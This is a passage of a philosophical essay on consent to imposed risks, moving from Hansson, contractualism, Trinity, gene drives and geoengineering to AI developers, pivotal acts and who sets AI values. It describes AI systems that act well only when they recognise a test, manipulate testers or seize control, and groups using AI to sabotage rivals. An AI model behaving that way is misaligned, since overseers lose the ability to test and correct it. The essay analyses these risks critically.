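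Hansson also doubts that planners can tell whose consent they need. A surgeon has one patient, but factory smoke may reach people in the next county or people who move to the town later. His most important objection is that informed consent asks people to accept or refuse a plan that others have already finished. If residents had taken part earlier, they might have proposed a different site or no factory at all. On the island, the scientists could easily list the 10,000 residents, so identifying them is less of a problem there, but the other two objections still apply.

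Individual consent may still be possible where people can avoid a risk one at a time. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) study tiny engineered particles whose dangers are still uncertain. They accept that individual consent is unsuitable when everyone is exposed together, but consider it for shoppers who buy products containing the particles and for employees who handle them. Even in these cases consent may not be valid, since an employee who depends on her job may not feel free to refuse.

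Medicine also has an aim that most patients share. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, argues that people disagree much more about the aims of new technologies. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, saw no need for them because the existing network already carried calls and messages. Telling them that the radiation risk was small would not have answered this objection. Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a fuller procedure than medical consent, in which people can question a project's purpose, but that each individual should have less power to decide the result.

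### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose us to risk and asks when they may override it. He reaches his answer by correcting four simpler ones:

1. People may impose a risk if the total benefit outweighs it. This would allow them to put one person in danger entirely for the sake of others.
2. They may do so only if the person at risk gains more than she loses. But a stranger's driving does her no good, so she could stop him.
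3. They may also do so if everyone runs the same risk and gains from the arrangement, as drivers do. This still forbids exchanges of different risks. A person may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while using the product of a factory that pollutes someone else's air.
4. They may do so if the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. But this could allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
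5. They may do so if the risk is part of an equitable system that works to her advantage.

In version A of the island, the release cuts every resident's ten-year risk of death from 1% to 0.07%, so it satisfies even the second rule. This counts in favour of the release but doesn't settle whether it is justified. Jonathan Parry's argument about rescue implies that an objector can forbid the scientists to count a benefit she has turned down, and Hansson's rule leaves open whether such benefits count.

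In version B, each objector's risk rises by about 0.07 percentage points and she gets nothing in return. The release therefore fails the second and third rules, and passes the fourth only if she gains elsewhere. Suppose her neighbours pay for a clinic. The island has 80 deaths a year from other causes, so about 240 of the 3,000 objectors would die of those causes in ten years without the clinic. A clinic that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 2.4 objectors, compared with the two the release is expected to kill, so the objectors would be slightly safer overall. But the release would save 95 of their neighbours, so the objectors might complain that they were like the labourers in the fourth rule. The fifth rule supports their demand for a better clinic.

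This is more useful than telling the scientists that 95 is greater than two, because it shows them how to improve the plan. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide what belongs to the system. If the system includes the roads, the harbour and the hospital, nearly every islander gains from it, and planners could use those gains to excuse almost any single risk. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and a workable version would need to limit which benefits planners may count.

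### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists decide what is permissible by comparing individual complaints, but they disagree about how to do this under risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists compare what happens to people in the outcome.

The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The first vaccine is better if we judge by outcomes, because about 1,000 children will die with the second, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. But the second gives every child better prospects. If full health is worth 10, life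 with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine's expected value for each child is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Someone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second vaccine for her, and Frick sees no reason to choose differently for a million children. T. M. Scanlon originally defended the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

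Rüger objects that prospects can depend on facts that shouldn't matter. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save the hostages' lives but leave them with minor scars. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists say you should save her, because her complaint against dying is much stronger than anyone's complaint against a scar. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Suppose death has a value of 0, life with a scar 9.5 and life without one 10. Each hostage then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let the hostage in the weak box die.

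This objection is serious because painting the boxes doesn't change what the person inside will suffer. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a version of the ex ante view that discounts complaints by objective risk instead of by risk estimated from what we know. This might avoid Rüger's conclusion, since there is already a fact about who is in the weak box. But this version would be harder to apply, because planners rarely know the objective risks to each person.

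The ex post view has trouble with ordinary public policy, since nearly every large project will probably kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. Counting objections based on actual outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, but counting only expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

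The table shows what both views imply about the island case, assuming that ex post contractualists consider how likely each outcome is, as Rüger recommends. It also includes the earlier case in which the disease threatens 70 million mainlanders, and a new one. In the new case, the disease causes lasting joint pain in everyone but kills nobody, while the mosquitoes give each of the 10,000 islanders a separate 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal reaction.

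| Case | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Release: everyone becomes safer | Release: about 100 deaths without it, against a 5% chance of 140 with it |
| Version B | Release: a resident's risk falls by 1.36 percentage points, while an objector's rises by 0.07 | Release, for the same reason as in version A |
| Version B, with the mainland | No release: an objector's risk rises by 1 in 1,500, while a mainlander's falls by 1 in 737,000 | Release: the mainlanders who would die have as much to lose as any objector |
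| Joint pain | Release, if each resident would be better off taking the risk | Probably no release: there is an 86% chance that someone dies |

So both views allow the release in version B, even though the objectors gain nothing from it. They disagree about the mainland because the ex ante view gives little weight to a benefit spread thinly over many people. Frick accepts that this can go too far. In one of his cases, rescuers can save a trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer. If the improvements would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, he would save the trapped man and accept two expected deaths. With 1,000 other miners, the expected deaths rise to 20, and he thinks principles outside contractualism should then prevail. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if its defenders can appeal to outside principles whenever it gives the wrong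 answer, and that ex post contractualists could do the same.

The ex ante view also has difficulty explaining what victims are owed after a failed release. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. If an objector had no good complaint about her prospects before the release, her death seems to be only bad luck. Most people would think the scientists owe her family more than sympathy, and the ex post view can explain why.

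Neither view gives much weight to an objector's refusal. Frick would tell every child in the vaccine case that the choice was in her best interest. In version A, the scientists could say the same to an objector, but she could reply that she had told them not to act on her behalf.

### Trinity

On 16 July 1945 the United States Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such an explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the entire atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced most of his colleagues that this couldn't happen. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that the reaction would always lose energy faster than it produced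 it. But they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable".

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there was any such chance. At Compton's limit, a risk of three in a million to each of about 2.3 billion people amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. Yet each person's complaint about her own risk would be tiny, and a soldier waiting to invade Japan would have had a much larger complaint against cancelling the bomb.

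That comparison leaves out how the deaths would be distributed. If 2.3 billion people each ran a separate risk of three in a million, about 6,900 would die and the rest would survive. With a single risk of burning the atmosphere, either everybody would die or nobody would. Hansson points out that averaging makes sense when good and bad luck even out over a long series of decisions, but nothing could even out a disaster on this scale. He also notes that, for non-experts, the main risk may be that the experts are wrong. In 1954 American physicists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb and got 15, because they hadn't expected one form of lithium to react as it did. The atmosphere's survival in 1945 therefore doesn't show that the physicists were entitled to run the test, and their best defence is that they had checked the physics carefully beforehand.

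Fallout was a more ordinary danger to people nearby, and a much more likely one. The Army kept soldiers ready to evacuate residents, but it did not warn the residents or move them, and afterwards it told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Fallout landed on ranches, gardens and the cisterns families drank from. In 2020, researchers from the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990 for people living downwind of the later tests in Nevada, but did not include New Mexico's residents until 2025.

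Nobody asked these families for their consent, so they had no chance to refuse. The war gave the Army a reason to hide what it was testing, but secrecy did not require leaving people in the path of the fallout, because the Army could have moved them under a false pretext. Even if officials thought the bomb would save many thousands of lives, they did not need to impose this part of the risk.

### Trials towards gene-drive mosquitoes

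A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Target Malaria wants to use one to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa, and has approached this in stages. In July 2019, in the village of Bana, its partners in Burkina Faso released about 6,400 genetically modified male mosquitoes that were sterile and carried no gene drive.

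The project sought individual consent from people whose homes its staff entered to collect mosquitoes. For the release itself, it sought the agreement of the village as a whole and a licence from the national biosafety agency. Opponents marched in the capital in 2018, but the release went ahead. The project's approach partly fits Asveld's recommendation, because villagers had several years of meetings and no individual had a veto. However, residents who met staff after the project had chosen its technology had little chance to propose a different way of fighting malaria.

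On 11 August 2025 the project released a second kind of male mosquito in the village of Souroukoudingan. Like the first kind, these males had no gene drive, but they were fertile and produced mostly male offspring. Within days the authorities sealed the project's facilities, and on 22 August the government ended the project's work in the country. Target Malaria said it had followed national law and had worked with the authorities since 2012.

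This refusal took effect immediately because a government made it. It is less clear whom the government spoke for, since army officers had taken power in 2022 and didn't ask the villagers who had agreed to the release whether it should stop. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria kills about 16,000 people a year in Burkina Faso. The trial wasn't meant to prevent those deaths directly, so the harm in stopping it was the delay to a technology that may or may not work.

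Another reason the government could stop the trial is that the released mosquitoes had no gene drive, so the modification should gradually disappear from the local population. With a gene drive, a ban eleven days after the release might have come too late, and the insects could have carried the change into Mali, Ghana or Côte d'Ivoire. A village's agreement is reasonable authorisation for a small, temporary trial nearby, but it would be much too little for a gene drive that could cross several borders. Hansson's difficulty of identifying who is affected would be greatest in that case.

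### Solar geoengineering

Some scientists want to study whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. A full programme would change the climate for everyone, possibly shifting rainfall from some regions to others, and nobody could opt out. In 2009 David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed that scientists should obtain the global public's consent, through its governments, even before they began field research.

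The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines this demand in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016). He distinguishes explicit consent from hypothetical consent and from implied consent, which others infer from people's conduct. He argues that writers on geoengineering have concentrated too much on explicit consent and should consider the other two. He is right that eight billion people can't each give explicit consent. But people hardly imply consent to a programme by continuing to live on Earth, since they have nowhere else to go, and hypothetical consent is weakest when somebody has already refused.

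Researchers at Harvard planned to test a high-altitude balloon in June 2021 from a site near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The first flight would have released no particles, and a later one would have released at most about two kilograms, mostly of chalk dust. That February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in the Nordic countries and Russia, opposed the plan. The council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee that nobody had consulted the Saami. They also objected to the technology itself, saying it could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

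At the end of March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying the balloon.

A right against risk doesn't explain this refusal well, because the balloon put hardly anyone in danger. Under both forms of contractualism, the flight would have been permissible if only its physical effects counted. The council objected to a step towards a technology that could affect everyone, and to other people taking that step nearby without asking. Those complaints are about who decides, so making the balloon safer would not have resolved them. They don't justify giving the council a veto over research everywhere, since people threatened by extreme heat also have a claim to know whether the technology could help them.

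The refusal worked partly because the researchers had set up a committee and listened to its advice. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons from Mexico containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government or the public. Mexico announced in January 2023, after the balloons had flown, that it would ban such experiments.

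## Developers of advanced AI and the people they have not asked

Companies that build advanced AI may do something no government can reverse, whereas Mexico could at least forbid further balloon launches. The companies have asked very few of the people who would be affected.

Companies developing advanced AI may expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe, because an AI system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they didn't intend. They may transform the economy if AI takes over much of the work people do for a living. They also choose the values that guide their systems' behaviour, and other people have to live with the results.

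People have stronger claims against some effects of AI than others. A translator who loses her customers to a cheaper AI is like the baker whose rival opens across the street, in that nobody needed her permission. She has a stronger complaint if AI makes nearly every trade unprofitable at once, but a government can still tax the companies and support her afterwards. She can avoid a chatbot whose values she dislikes, though not one that her bank uses to decide on loans. She can't avoid or undo a catastrophe that kills her, so developers most need permission when they risk causing one.

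### The taxi at the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his three passengers whether to jump a bridge that has started to lift. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Altman doesn't know the odds, he has eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and he hasn't asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

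His wider argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers may soon be able to build AI that is far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
2. Unless they manage to give it the right goals, it may pursue goals that conflict with human survival.
3. They can't show that this risk is small. Their tests can't cover every situation, a clever enough system may behave well only because it recognises a test, and a manipulative one could influence the testers.
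4. Nobody may impose a substantial risk of killing everyone without being able to show that it is small, or without society's democratic consent.
5. So the companies are wrong to race ahead.

People disagree most about how large the risk is. Häggström puts it in double-digit percentages and notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25%. But the argument doesn't depend on either figure, because Häggström places the burden of proof on the developers. That is reasonable when a mistake could kill everyone and nobody could correct it. He says he would accept a risk of one in 10³⁰.

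The comparison with the taxi is weaker. A passenger with 40 years left to live gives up almost five months of expected life (1% of 40 years) to save five minutes. If AI could add decades to everyone's life, a 1% risk might be worth taking for many people. The comparison therefore suits a slightly better chatbot more than a technology that could cure most diseases. No catastrophe followed when OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, but that does not show the release was safe.

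Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he thinks AI might save us from other dangers. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström warns against allowing 2% for each new model. If the risks were independent, humanity would have a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98^35). Most releases may carry almost no risk, so this calculation probably overstates the danger, but a company that allows itself 2% for every release sets no limit on the total risk.

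A more basic problem is that people have different Faust parameters. In the legend, Faust stakes his own soul. Aaronson's 2% is a reason for him to accept a gamble, but not to impose it on a neighbour who would accept only a one-in-a-billion risk.

Like Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström thinks that giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large project, so he doesn't call for one. But he argues that the companies still owe the public a democratic decision, since even success would upend the labour market and the rest of society. He thinks such a decision would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

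Economic upheaval alone doesn't establish the need for a decision beforehand, because legislatures can respond to upheaval as it happens, as they did with cars. The case for deciding beforehand is much stronger when the risk is extinction. Häggström's standard for elections may also be too high, because voters rarely know much about any technical subject. An elected body that had examined the risk and could halt the work would address most of his concern.

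Consent would still have to come from the right body. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Most of the leading AI companies are American, and Americans make up about 4% of that population. No institution can hold a worldwide vote. The nearest substitute is an agreement among governments, though many governments don't represent the people they rule.

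### An operation on eight billion patients

People also die under the status quo, about 170,000 of them every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone died at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everybody, increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. The limit would be 33% if a successful launch added only 20 years, and 2.4% for someone who valued the benefits no more than one extra year of life.

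Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose their work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year. The best time to launch, in his basic model, is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) = about 19%.

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. At that point, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before they could benefit. The formula favours launching immediately if the risk starts at 5%, waiting eight months if it starts at 20%, and waiting about nine years if it starts at 50%.

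The result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's 2.5% a year comes from dividing one by 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are in little danger of dying next year, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the lower rate, under the formula it is better to wait until the risk falls to about 6%, although this figure would rise as the people now alive grew older. A 19% risk means about a billion more expected deaths than a 6% risk.

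In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He leaves future generations out of his calculations and says the calculations don't by themselves support any policy. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the omission by saying that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is how societies usually decide, but it doesn't show that they should ignore those people when the risk is extinction.

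Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a heart patient, like Mary Schloendorff, is entitled to refuse an operation. Superintelligence would be a single operation on everyone, and Bostrom's analysis implies that the patients would make different choices, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. That is a good reason to count their interests, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone else.

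People's preferences may also differ from those assumed in the model. Häggström suspects that few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks dismissing their reluctance as confusion would be paternalistic. He offers no survey to support his guess, but Bostrom himself accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

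### "Someone else will build it"

A developer can accept all these objections and still argue that stopping would protect nobody, because less careful rivals would carry on. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet based on this kind of reasoning.

Häggström replies that this explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. He describes how the race grew out of mutual distrust. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the good of humanity, OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company could say it was safer than the last, but it also added another competitor to the race.

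Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company, whose risk would be 10%, joins the race and is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies cut corners, adding six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 21%. So the careful company reduces the danger only if it doesn't speed up the race too much, and it is badly placed to judge this because it wants to take part.

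Anthropic's safety policy shows where this reasoning can lead. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A company level with its rivals may achieve little by stopping alone. But Bostrom observes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If every company adopted the same condition, it might never require any of them to stop, however dangerous their systems became.

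A developer who races only because others won't stop has good reason to want a rule that stops everyone. Amodei moved toward such a rule in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In July, employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Such appeals make it harder for the companies to claim that the race is beyond anyone's control. They also show that some of the people who know the technology best share the objectors' concern about its speed.

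### What the public says it wants

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

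Americans have mixed views of the technology, however. A September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but 50% said it was good for them personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of AI causing human extinction.

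Campaigners have asked more directly about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the existing unregulated development.

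The institute published these results with a statement signed by AI pioneers, religious leaders, politicians and celebrities. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK".

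The institute campaigns for regulation and sometimes claims more than its survey supports. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the survey found only that 5% supported unregulated development, and some of the other 95% may have wanted a well-regulated race or had no opinion. Still, pollsters who don't campaign for regulation also find that most Americans want AI to slow down.

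These polls are good evidence that the companies lack the public's agreement, but they don't determine what the companies may do. Nearly all the respondents are American, and many had probably thought little about the subject. Opinion about AI could change as quickly as opinion about Stockholm's congestion charge did, and in either direction. Many people also expect not to get what they want. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

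### Laws, promises and customers

Developers might say they already have permission because the law allows their work. This is a good answer to the translator, but a legislature that has never considered a risk of extinction has hardly authorised anyone to impose it.

Developers have a better argument when a government knows about the risk and decides not to act. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and he won an election. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI, but a president doesn't lose his authority whenever a policy is unpopular. His decision may authorise much of what developers do within the United States. It is much weaker authorisation for putting Kenyans or Brazilians at risk, since they have no vote in American elections. A majority's power over its own citizens also has limits,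 and imposing a substantial risk of killing all of them probably exceeds those limits.

Voluntary promises may make technology companies more careful, but they don't give the public any control. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which The Pulse of NH describes as an agreement to police themselves. NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. In Philip Pettit's terms, people remain dominated if their safety depends on a company keeping its word.

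The companies can also point to their hundreds of millions of users. Someone who signs up for a chatbot accepts certain risks to herself, such as bad advice, but she can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of her neighbour. Using the product doesn't show that she approves of the industry either. She may use AI at work every day because her colleagues do, and still vote to slow it down. In the ABC poll, more people said AI was good for them than said it was good for society, so at least 8% of Americans must think it benefits them without thinking it benefits society.

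Most Americans say they want something that seems closer to a licence. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND and found very strong support for monitoring AI. A public licensing body that could refuse permission before a dangerous system was built or released would give people a check that current law and voluntary promises don't.

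### Whom a ban would override

A ban on superintelligence would go against the wishes of researchers who want to build it and patients who hope it will cure them. The October 2025 statement would require public buy-in to lift the ban but not to impose it. Supporters can defend this difference by arguing that developers create a new danger for other people, while a ban mainly stops them from doing so. Mill's harm principle allows society to restrain people to prevent harm to others.

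A woman with a fatal disease may still have a complaint. She can't demand that strangers invent a cure, but she can ask the state not to stop willing researchers from helping her without a very good reason. If the ban delays a cure by five years and she dies in the third, lifting it later does nothing for her. Preventing a 10% chance of extinction would be a good enough reason, but preventing a one-in-a-billion chance would not, because that amounts to only eight expected deaths. The state also owes her a ban no wider than necessary, which would allow narrower medical AI. Several supporters of the statement want to keep such tools.

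Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Companies might move to less careful countries, or armies might continue development in secret. Better chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive when it ended. Governments might use the surveillance needed for enforcement to control their citizens, or never lift the ban. These dangers affect how a ban should be designed, though they don't refute the case for one. For example, a ban that expired unless legislatures renewed it would be less likely to become permanent by default.

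### One group stops everyone else

Some people who fear extinction doubt that governments will ever agree on a ban. They have proposed that the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to stop everybody else, an example of what they call a "pivotal act". The group might hack its rivals' computers or send tiny robots to destroy the specialised chips that AI needs. The usual argument is:

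1. Advanced AI could kill everyone if its makers don't get its goals right.
2. If the first group to build a safe system lets others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts the dangers in the first two steps but denies that the conclusion follows. He argues in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) that such a group wouldn't have to do everything itself. Long before its system could defeat every rival, the group could show influential outsiders the system's alarming abilities and help them regulate the technology. He thinks that humanity may need a way to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning it.

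Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Rival companies would fear an attack and hurry to finish first. The group planning the act would have to hire people willing to break into other companies' property. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he points out that a chief executive would have to worry about these people turning on her too, for "their own notion of the greater good". Once the group had a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

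Critch objects to a single person, institution or machine drastically changing how humanity develops AI, but not to the change itself. In the follow-up he imagines many organisations making the internet more secure and setting up a shared network of devices that can disable runaway AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this might be just as frightening, because someone would have to control the devices, and that vague plans sound safer than specific ones. He said he had used "burn all GPUs", the chips used for AI, as his own example to be frank about how scary such plans are. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't make a private company a better choice to control the devices. Another commenter on the original essay doubted that regulation would work, but agreed that preparing a pivotal act would probably create enemies and spread fear.

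The best moral defence of a pivotal act is that it protects people from a threat. A company has no right to expose everyone to a large risk of death, so destroying its chips could be more like disarming an attacker than robbing an innocent person. But the group would have to be very sure that its own AI would work as intended. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% without the act. If the group's AI works, the act reduces this to 5%, and if it doesn't, everyone dies. The act then reduces the overall risk only if the AI is more than about 84% likely to work. The groups most likely to try are those that overestimate their systems, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

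Even a successful act would leave one group with power over everyone else. That group would have to stay in power for as long as others could rebuild their chips, and nobody could remove it. People who had objected to companies risking their lives would have no say over the company that had saved them. An emergency might excuse stopping one dangerous system that was about to escape, but it wouldn't justify permanent rule over the technology.

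### Who chooses an AI's values

Someone also has to decide what an AI should refuse to do, whose wishes it should obey, and what it should say about disputed moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish this choice from the technical problem of making the AI behave as its makers decided. Companies often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on a written list of principles. Neither technique determines who should choose the raters or write the list. That could be philosophers or the public.

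The argument for public control begins with the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether any values are correct. A company therefore cannot justify the values it builds into AI by proving them correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic control hope to fill by giving a say to everyone the AI affects.

Public control might also produce better answers. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if each of 101 voters is independently 55% likely to be right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is 99.9%. But voters influence each other, so their judgments are not independent. And if each voter is only 45% likely to be right, the majority in a large group will almost always be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could hold their own vote and claim the same advantage. The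 theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and many supporters of public control doubt that there is one.

Steingrüber and Baum find it more promising to argue that public control prevents illegitimate coercion. This argument works only if an AI's values can coerce its users, that coercion would be illegitimate without a democratic decision, such a decision would make it legitimate, and rule by experts could not. A user who dislikes one chatbot's answers can usually try another, so the first condition often fails. It is easier to meet if one company controls the market or a government uses the AI to decide who receives benefits. They therefore suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and protecting people against AI monopolies.

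In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for much wider participation in decisions about AI. He doubts that most of these decisions need public participation to be legitimate, and points out that legislatures and regulators already exist. Participation also takes time and money, so people with more of both may have more influence. He would rather make government agencies more democratic than consult the public about every design choice. His argument is persuasive for ordinary products, but less so where no agency has the power or knowledge to check a company.

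Companies have experimented with public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model to follow the results. The exercise showed that the public can help write such rules. But Anthropic chose the participants' task and decided what to do with their answers, so participants could influence the rules without controlling them.

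Anthropic's constitution for its AI model, Claude, published in January 2026, deals directly with overriding people for the greater good. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid drastic action on its own judgement and, if it thinks something is seriously wrong, to raise concerns, ask for authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic's reasons resemble those that should make human planners hesitate. Claude may know only some of the facts, someone may be deceiving it, and a plausible chain of reasoning can end in a harmful conclusion. Many copies of Claude also run at once, so one mistake can happen thousands of times.

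The constitution accepts that this caution may rule out acting alone in cases where it would have been right. It also forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. Its criteria for legitimacy include whether people gain power through a fair process, stay accountable and act openly, and a secret pivotal act would not meet them.

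Written principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them, and Häggström's doubts about testing apply here too. Anthropic also holds Claude to a standard it doesn't apply to itself. It asks Claude not to take drastic steps without authorisation, while it continues to develop a technology that its own chief executive considers potentially catastrophic. Anthropic writes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. It can defend continuing only by showing that the race would be more dangerous without it, and people outside the company don't get to decide whether it has shown that.
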